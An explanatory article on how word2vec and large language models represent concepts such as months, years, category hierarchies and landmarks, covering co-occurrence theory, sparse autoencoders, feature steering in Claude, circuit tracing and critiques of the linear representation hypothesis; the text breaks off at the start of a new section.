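Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that repeats once a year scales all twelve months' values by the same factor, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. The same is true of the sine wave and of faster waves that repeat two, three or more times a year. Each principal component of the months' vectors is one of these waves. The slowest sine and cosine are the strongest, and together they place each month on a circle.

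The sizes of the waves depend on how quickly the association weakens. Suppose that a month has an association of 1 with itself, and that each further month of separation multiplies the association by $q$. Contributions from both directions around the year count, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. The wave that repeats $n$ times a year then has the amplitude

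$$A_n=\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(30°n)+q^2}}$$

If the association halves with each month, $q$ is 0.5. In the researchers' notation, this is a decay parameter $\sigma$ of about 0.24, on a scale where the year has length 2. The first two amplitudes are

$$A_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{6\times0.384}}\approx0.57,\qquad A_2=\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{6\times0.75}}\approx0.41$$

Multiplying the cosines and sines by these amplitudes gives the first four coordinates of each month.

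| Month | Angle | Wave that repeats once a year | Wave that repeats twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0° | (0.57, 0) | (0.41, 0) |
| February | 30° | (0.49, 0.29) | (0.20, 0.35) |
| March | 60° | (0.29, 0.49) | (−0.20, 0.35) |
| April | 90° | (0, 0.57) | (−0.41, 0) |
| May | 120° | (−0.29, 0.49) | (−0.20, −0.35) |
| June | 150° | (−0.49, 0.29) | (0.20, −0.35) |
| July | 180° | (−0.57, 0) | (0.41, 0) |
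| August | 210° | (−0.49, −0.29) | (0.20, 0.35) |
| September | 240° | (−0.29, −0.49) | (−0.20, 0.35) |
| October | 270° | (0, −0.57) | (−0.41, 0) |
| November | 300° | (0.29, −0.49) | (−0.20, −0.35) |
| December | 330° | (0.49, −0.29) | (0.20, −0.35) |

The first two coordinates trace the familiar circle and account for 43% of the variance among the months in this example. The next two account for 22% and complete two cycles a year, so January and July have the same position in them. Adding the third coordinate bends the circle into a saddle, shown in a figure that Karkada and colleagues call "Calendar Pringles". They also turned dates such as "January 1" into single tokens, and the vectors for the 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

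The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves and how often each repeats, but usually not their absolute sizes. One reason is that the real $M^*$ has many negative eigenvalues, while the simplest version of the theory assumes it has none.

### Years and states

Years differ from months because the sequence of years has two ends. The components are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the range. The first component roughly orders the years from oldest to most recent, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe-shaped curve. This curve appears for the years 1700 to 2020 in both the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2 2B.

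The curve for the word vectors departs from the theory at the two world wars, where it has kinks because Wikipedia's many articles about the wars link those years more strongly than their dates alone would. Gemma 2 2B splits a year into digits, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than the theory predicts.

The waves help to explain why linear probes can read the years of events and the latitudes and longitudes of places from a language model's hidden states, as Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had found. A probe's weighted sum of waves can approximate a steadily rising line. Karkada and colleagues proved that for many points spaced evenly around a ring, the squared error with the $n$ slowest sine–cosine pairs is at most about $0.61/n$ of the total variation, or about 6% with ten pairs.

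For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that the association between two states falls with the distance between their centres. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the researchers calculated the components numerically. The leading components change slowly across the map, so neighbouring states have similar values. The components of the word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B looked similar, and the word vectors with few dimensions followed the map more closely.

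This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months. The researchers chose the two parameters of the distance formula by eye and compared the maps visually. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

### Removing the links between months

The derivation seems to make the circle depend on texts that mention two months together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set all the associations between months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the removed associations.

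The information came from neighbouring words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". December and January have similar vectors because they share many neighbours, just as "coffee" and "tea" have similar vectors because both occur near "cup" and "milk".

The seasonal pattern survives because it involves so many words. If a vocabulary contained 1,200 seasonal words, including the months, there would be 1.44 million associations among them. Only 144 of these, or 0.01%, would be between months. Vectors of limited length keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and removing so few associations hardly affects a strong pattern. The researchers proved that, in a simplified model, this effect vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows.

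The months also formed a circle with a much smaller table, which held only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words and still had no links between months. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. Adding more words from the vocabulary reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

This explains more than the first derivation did. A model can learn the order of the months from what people write about in each one, so it can place March next to April without reading that March comes before April.

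### The two meanings of "May"

"May" is also a verb, as in "it may rain". Word2vec combines both uses in one vector, which lies away from the month's place on the circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore left "May" out when they calculated the axes for their main plots of word vectors.

The language model had the same problem when the prompt contained only the name of the month, and "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became clearer. The first words of the prompt rule out the verb, so attention can separate the two meanings, as it does for "bank".

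### Broad and narrow categories

Kinds of animal form a tree instead of a line or a circle. Owls are birds, birds are animals, and animals are organisms. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park and colleagues (2025) explain how a language model could represent such a tree by considering what directions in the model should do. Steering the model from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal it represents, but not how likely it is to represent an animal at all.

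This is possible if the vector for a narrower concept is the broader concept's vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Suppose "animal" has the vector (2, 0, 0), "bird" has (2, 1, 0) and "fish" has (2, 0, 1). Both narrower concepts have a dot product of 4 with "animal", so they count equally as animals. The step from "bird" to "fish" is (0, −1, 1), which has a dot product of 0 with "animal".

Park and colleagues compute the vector for a concept from many words rather than one. The vector for "animal", for example, comes from the unembeddings of many words for animals. In Gemma's unembeddings, they find that the difference between the vectors for a narrower concept and a broader one is approximately perpendicular to the vector for the broader one.

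Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for this geometry. They use WordNet as the tree. They found that the closer two words are in it, the more often they occur together. On average, the association in Wikipedia falls with the number of steps $d$ between the words approximately as

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$$

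Each step reduces the association by about 71%. The association is 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", one step apart, and 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", two steps apart.

As with the months, the associations determine the principal components. Take a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Filling in the table for these seven words with the formula gives these as the four strongest patterns:

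| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals is stronger because it draws on the associations among six words, while the split between birds and fish draws on those between only two. Nava and Wyart proved that broad splits are stronger than finer ones in any regular tree where the association falls with distance. According to the 2025 theory of word2vec, stronger patterns appear earlier in training, so a model should learn to separate plants from animals before birds from fish.

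### Tests on WordNet trees

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on words that are single tokens in Gemma 2B. After removing words whose meaning was unclear, they had 11,735 nouns. From these they took trees of 15 words, with two branches at each of three levels. Only 21 words, such as "organism" and "cognition", could be the top of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

For every tree, they compared the patterns that the formula predicts with those in two sets of vectors, each with 2,048 numbers per word. The first set was word2vec-style vectors computed from Wikipedia. The second was Gemma 2B's unembeddings, rescaled so that the vocabulary as a whole varied equally in every direction. Individual patterns can't be matched reliably because "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" are equally strong and can mix, so they measured how far the $k$ strongest predicted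 patterns and the $k$ strongest actual ones cover the same part of the space. The score is 1 for a perfect match and averages $k/15$ for random patterns.

Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than a control in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. They also did better than a stricter control, which kept a tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions. Smaller trees of seven words could be built from 144 different top words, and most of these trees still scored above the stricter control. A different formula for the decline in association gave similar results.

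The match was much weaker in the hidden states, which the researchers took from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B using single-word prompts such as "Cat". The scores remained above the controls, but only the unembeddings, which are fixed vectors like word2vec's, clearly agreed with word2vec.

### Why the differences are nearly perpendicular

Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' perpendicularity check to vectors built only from their formula. The differences were again nearly perpendicular to the broader concepts, even though these vectors reflected only distance in the tree.

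The seven-word tree shows how this can happen. Here the concept vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". By the formula, the difference between "bird" and this average has a cosine of −0.04 with the average, so the two are almost perpendicular. With the wrong parent, the average of "plant", "flower" and "tree", the cosine is −0.56. Part of the result follows from averaging alone. The differences between the members and their average always sum to zero, so one member can have a large difference in the direction of the average only if the others offset it.

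So perpendicular differences are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories. Park and colleagues could still be right about what the directions can do, because a direction that comes from co-occurrence can be useful for steering a model from "bird" to "fish". But their theory predicts exactly perpendicular differences, so any deviation is an imperfection, whereas the statistical account predicts small deviations even without noise.

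Both accounts fit categories that form a neat tree better than ones that overlap. In WordNet, some words belong to several broader categories, and Nava and Wyart kept only one of these for each word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* proposes to allow for overlap by treating each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", as a direction with a threshold, and a category as the region where a word passes the thresholds for all the category's attributes. A narrower category such as "eagle" has more attributes, such as "can hunt", so its region is smaller. Two regions can overlap even if neither contains the other.

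### Calculating with days and months

Word vectors for the months can form a circle, but word2vec can't use it to answer a question about dates. Language models can use such circles to answer these questions, at least in part. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find groups of related directions in hidden states. They found circles of days, months and 20th-century years in GPT-2, and of days and months in Mistral 7B, though they weren't looking for circles in particular.

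They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days, correct answers out of 49 | Months, correct answers out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles for days and months but can't do the calculation. It did about as well as guessing, which would get 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right on average.

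To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the day or month in the question. They moved it to the position of another day or month on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire hidden state. The models therefore use the circle to identify which day or month the question names.

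A model could also use the circle of months to calculate. Adding three months would mean turning by 90 degrees, and passing from December to January would need no special treatment. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circles to calculate, so it was natural to expect language models to do the same.

### Six plus August is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. The model uses the same addition for days, hours and ordinary sums.

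On questions with steps of up to one full cycle, the model was correct 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". If the model rotated a circle, there would be no obvious reason for these questions to be harder.

The researchers located the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the question. The circle of months is present at the month's token, but at the last token they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers.

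They confirmed this by moving information between different kinds of question. When they took the part of the hidden state that represents the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model gave the expected answer in at least 40% of cases for days, months and hours. For months, it did so about as often as it normally answers correctly.

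The reverse also worked. Inserting the corresponding part from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum usually produced 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The hidden state distinguished 3 from 15, although both lead to March. In 63% of the tests on month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into a month.

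The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The model also uses other periods, including 2 and 5, but not 12 for months or 7 for days. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward part of layer 18. The neurons fall into groups that each handle one period.

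This is compatible with the earlier experiments. Engels and colleagues changed the month at its own token, before the addition, and the answer changed accordingly. Their experiment showed that the model uses the circle to identify the month, but not that it adds by rotating the circle.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle could also represent times that fall between its points. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

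In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that the circle of days consists of seven separate states. Clock times shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

They then asked the model to complete prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state at "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely in directions outside the circle.

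Uncertainty about the day doesn't put hidden states in the gaps between days either. When a prompt said that a flight leaves "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mostly shifted all seven days together, which preserved their arrangement. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the spread of each day's hidden states fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius.

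Days may be a special case, since there are only seven of them, and a model that converts days into numbers only has to identify the day. The researchers left continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work. But their results show that a smooth curve through a few points doesn't prove that the model represents anything between them.

### What counts of word pairs don't explain

Language models also calculate with curves that have ends. Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a model determines when to insert a line break, which requires counting. The model represents quantities along a rippled curve and uses the curve's shape to place the break. Karkada and colleagues explain the ripples as the faster waves that their theory predicts for any long sequence.

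Here too, the theory can use the table of word pairs to predict that August and September are neighbours on a circle, but it can't predict how a model calculates with months. When Llama is asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 and uses the sum, 14, to look up the month. GPT-2 has the same kind of circle but can't answer the question.

The theory also gives each word a single position, so it can't explain how the layers move "May" back into place, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open problem. It also can't explain David and Fomin's finding that a prompt can arrange the days of the week in a new order. In both cases the table of word pairs stays the same and only the text before the word changes.

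## The Golden Gate Bridge and other concepts that are not single words

Word2vec can have a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge if the name is a phrase token, but not for "the orange bridge in San Francisco" or for a mistake in computer code, which can take countless forms. A language model computes hidden states for any text, so it could represent the bridge or the mistake however it is written. To find out whether it does, researchers have to search for the concept among the thousands of unlabelled numbers in those hidden states.

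Linear probes can detect a concept if researchers already have it in mind and can supply examples. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of features from unlabelled hidden states without needing the concepts in advance, and researchers then work out what each feature represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Like the sparse coding of word vectors, the method assumes that a feature is a direction. It also assumes that a model represents more features than it has coordinates. A model can do this because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and because only a few features are active at a time.

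Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. An encoder first computes the activity of each feature $i$ in the hidden state $x$:

$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the number $b_i$. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its activity and adds up the results, along with a constant vector $c$:

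$$\hat x=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over many hidden states:

$$|x-\hat x|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,|d_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The second term includes the length $|d_i|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

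Here is an invented dictionary of three features for hidden states with only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The constant vector is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | max(0, $x_1-x_2$) |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | max(0, $x_2-x_1$) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (1, 1) | max(0, $x_1+x_2-4$) |

Suppose a text about some other bridge gives the hidden state (4, 0). Only "bridges" is active, with strength 4. The state (0, 4) activates only "San Francisco", and (4, 4) activates only "Golden Gate Bridge". Four times (1, 1) reproduces (4, 4) exactly, as would four times "bridges" plus four times "San Francisco". But the penalty is $5.7\lambda$ for the single feature and would be $8\lambda$ for the pair, so the loss is lower with the single feature.

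### What activates the features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Earlier work had applied sparse autoencoders to relatively small models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on hidden states from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

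One of these features responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, its average activity was higher than any other feature's. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

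Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active when a Python program used the misspelled name "rihgt" for a variable called "right", and for the same mistake in two other programming languages. It also responded to other errors, such as dividing by zero or adding a number to text. It did not respond to "turn rihgt" in English directions, so it was not a general detector of misspellings.

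A feature for addition was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on "bar" when the program defined "bar" as a function that adds, but not when the program defined it as one that multiplies. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that added. A fixed vector for "bar" could not encode whether the function adds or multiplies, because that depends on the program.

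Features for related concepts have similar directions, much as related words have similar vectors. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. Larger dictionaries make finer distinctions. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

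Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The model could still represent a concept that had no feature of its own, since several features can identify a concept together. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together pick out New York City.

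### Turning features up and down

A feature can respond to a concept without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, the researchers held a feature's activity at a chosen value while the model produced text.

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activity, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it normally replied that it was an artificial intelligence and had none, but with the feature turned up, its answer began, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" (quoted in Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

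Turning up the code-error feature made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Setting the feature to a large negative value made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have given without its mistake. When the text also ended with an extra prompt symbol, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt. Turning up the addition feature made the model answer that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explain that the function returned the sum.

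These experiments set features well outside their normal range, so they show what a feature can do, but not how much it contributes to ordinary text. Removing a feature that is already active tests its contribution more directly. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how this changed the probability of "sad" relative to "happy". The two features with the largest effects represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Some other very active features, such as one for the word "alone", had less effect on the answer, so the most active features are not always the most important.

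People can also read too much into a feature. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for lying and for seeking power, but warns that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the Golden Gate Bridge feature resembles a human concept because it responds to many descriptions of the bridge, reaches its highest activity only for the bridge, and affects what the model does. They consider the last condition necessary because any system that predicts text well will have internal quantities that correlate with things in the world.

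### The opposite of "small" in three languages

If a feature responds to a concept in several languages, the model might also use the same computation in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, investigated this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and tracing how features influenced each other as the model produced its answer. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called the cross-layer transcoder, which describes the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts as sums of features.

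Of the 27 features identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The multilingual features represented the word "small", the relation "opposite of" and the idea "large". Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

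| Features replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite of" | "Synonym of", from an English prompt | A word meaning "small" |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The answer in that other language |

The researchers could swap the relation without changing the word or the language. The "synonym" features changed the answer only when they were about four times as active as in the original English prompt. The account is also incomplete, because a key link from the "opposite of" features to "large" ran through attention, which the method can't trace.

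To measure how many features languages share, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If 60 features were active for an English paragraph and 50 for its French translation, with 40 in common, the overlap would be $40/70$, or 57%. The measured overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at the beginning and end of the model. It was also higher than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. But English had a special role, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations.

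Later work supports the view that language-specific processing matters most near the output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a small set of frequently active features in the final layers that help select the language. Changing these features could suppress one language and substitute another.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the test with opposites in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of features from a learned dictionary. Hundreds of neurons strongly represented the language, while only tens represented the word's meaning or an attribute. The language neurons were most common in the final layers, the meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons were only in the middle layers. So a learned dictionary is not always necessary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, 82% of the features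 that Templeton and colleagues sampled had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their best-matching neuron.

### Concepts that the text doesn't name

A language model can also represent something that the text only implies. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has to identify Texas first, then Austin. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers found evidence of these two steps in Claude Haiku in 2025 and in Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. Both findings relied on people interpreting diagrams by hand. *ADAG* introduced software that groups parts of the model with similar roles and describes each group automatically.

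In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, but it activated features for the condition, including some that usually responded most strongly to the word itself. The model suggested checking for disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, when asked which other symptom to look for. When the researchers suppressed the features, it instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

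A concept can be active before the model writes the word for it. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed words earlier in the line, so the model was preparing for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

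A model can also write a word without first representing the concept. When prompted to combine the first letters of four words, the model wrote "BOMB", but the researchers found that it had assembled the letters separately and had not represented the whole word beforehand.

### From "king" and "queen" to a general hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the offsets between word vectors, such as the one from "king" to "queen". Steering a language model uses the same arithmetic, adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states. The hypothesis became popular after Elhage and colleagues (2022) stated it for neural networks in general. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

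There is some theory behind it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes that hidden concepts, such as topic or gender, generate both the text so far, $x$, and the next token. If the text and the next token nearly determine the concepts, and some further conditions hold, the final vector that a model learns for the text is approximately

$$\lambda(x)\approx A\,\ell(x)+b$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the logarithms of the probabilities of all the possible combinations of concepts, given the text. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. Changing one concept then moves the vector in a direction that depends on $A$. This would explain why offsets, steering vectors and linear probes can all work.

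Proofs of this kind concern the last layer. But Lee and colleagues point out that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

The connection with word2vec may go beyond the form of the arithmetic. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B found that a linear map tends to represent a relation well when its word pairs often occur together in the training text. A linear map worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. Co-occurrence also determines word2vec's offsets, but the study did not establish that co-occurrence causes the linear maps in language models.

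### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak one, in which some are. The circles of days and months are counterexamples to the strong version. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

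The result of probing can also depend on which feature researchers test for. Researchers trained a GPT-style model on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, and used linear probes to find the state of the board. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, but reached 99% at telling whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Since the players take turns, the current player's pieces are black on one move and white on the next. A researcher who had tested only colours might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

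Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should name the model, layer, feature, set of texts and acceptable level of error. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that a linear probe at layer 15 of a certain model recognizes French in a collection of news articles with less than 2% error.

Probes can provide evidence that a model forms a linear representation, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. Such experiments provide causal evidence that models use features for the Golden Gate Bridge, code errors, addition, opposites, an unnamed diagnosis and a planned rhyme, at least in the prompts that researchers tested. For many other features in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as those for Rosalind Franklin, Rwanda or a position in a list, the published evidence is mainly the text that activates them. The overlap between translated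 paragraphs was also observed without changing the hidden state.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that even an offset and a probe's weights are different kinds of object. Suppose both are (1, 1), and someone doubles the first coordinate of every hidden state and adjusts the rest of the model so that its predictions stay the same. The offset becomes (2, 1), but the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. Evidence about a steering vector therefore doesn't automatically apply to a probe, even if their numbers are similar.

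### Different dictionaries from the same data

If sparse autoencoders found the features a model really uses, training one twice should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same hidden states in the same order, with different random starting values. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in another, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their directions.

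Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched features had a clear meaning, so they were not just noise, but shared features were easier to interpret on average.

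Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space, not a complete list of the model's features. In the invented example, a dictionary could represent the state (4, 4) exactly with either one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or separate features for bridges and San Francisco. The penalty is lower for the single feature, but real training can end with many different dictionaries.

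The percentage of shared features depends on the method. Most of these dictionaries allowed a fixed number of active features. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on activity instead, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, shared more features, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of this type found that over 90% were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. The 30% figure therefore can't be applied directly to Claude's features. The instability also doesn't invalidate the causal tests, which show that particular directions affect the output whether or not another dictionary would contain them.

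### Concepts with a curved shape

Another objection is that representing a concept may take more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, days and colours in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours varied around a circle by hue and along another dimension by lightness. When the researchers moved hidden states gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This doesn't show that the points in between represent times between the two days, and Gupta and colleagues' experiments are evidence against that interpretation.

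A sparse autoencoder can describe such a shape by using the same small group of features for every point, with different activities, or by dividing the shape into pieces and using different features for each. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in practice, autoencoders mix the two. Some features respond to a narrow range of values, while others overlap and duplicate each other, so no single feature reveals the whole shape.

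This also makes steering unreliable. Suppose a circle has a radius of 1, and two features point from its centre to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point on the circle halfway between them is about (0.7, 0.7). Raising the activity of the second feature by 2 gives (0.7, 2.7), which is far outside the circle, at a distance of 2.8 from its centre. To move along the circle between the two features, one has to become weaker as the other becomes stronger.

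Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes also explain some of the differences between dictionaries. The same circle can be cut into pieces in many ways, so two dictionaries could share few features and still describe it equally well. The researchers propose searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This search recovered the original shapes in artificial data. They consider it the best available option for real models, but not a reliable one, because many features in those models respond to mixtures of things.

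Curved concepts conflict with the idea that each concept has one direction, but some linear accounts allow them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a linear representation can have several dimensions. The circle of months lies in a plane, which is a linear object just as a line is.

### Labels that fit only part of a feature

People or language models name a sparse autoencoder's features after training, usually by looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so the name may not fit the other texts that activate it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" responded strongly to trains, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together.

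To measure this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label in about 1,000 examples for each of four features. The text nearly always matched when the feature was strongly active, but less often when it was weakly active. The researchers chose these four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the result doesn't apply to features in general. In a separate comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were easier to interpret on average.

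It is harder to test whether a feature responds to everything its label covers, because researchers would need an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. The feature might also represent something narrower than the label suggests.

A label can also be too narrow. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes that Tarng and colleagues found in 2025. It responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes in a picture. Someone who saw only the English examples might have called it a feature for the word "eye".

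## How to compare a word2vec vector with a language model's

Word2vec stores one vector for "coffee". Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so fifty sentences that each contain the word once produce 1,600 hidden states for it. To compare the two models, a researcher has to pick one of these hidden states or combine several, and this choice can determine which model looks better.

Comparing the vectors number by number doesn't work either. A word2vec vector often has 300 coordinates, while this Llama model's hidden states have 4,096. Even two word2vec models with the same number of coordinates have unrelated coordinates if their training started from different random values. Researchers therefore compare the relations among many words in one model with those in the other, or test what they can predict from each model's vectors.

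### Getting one vector per word

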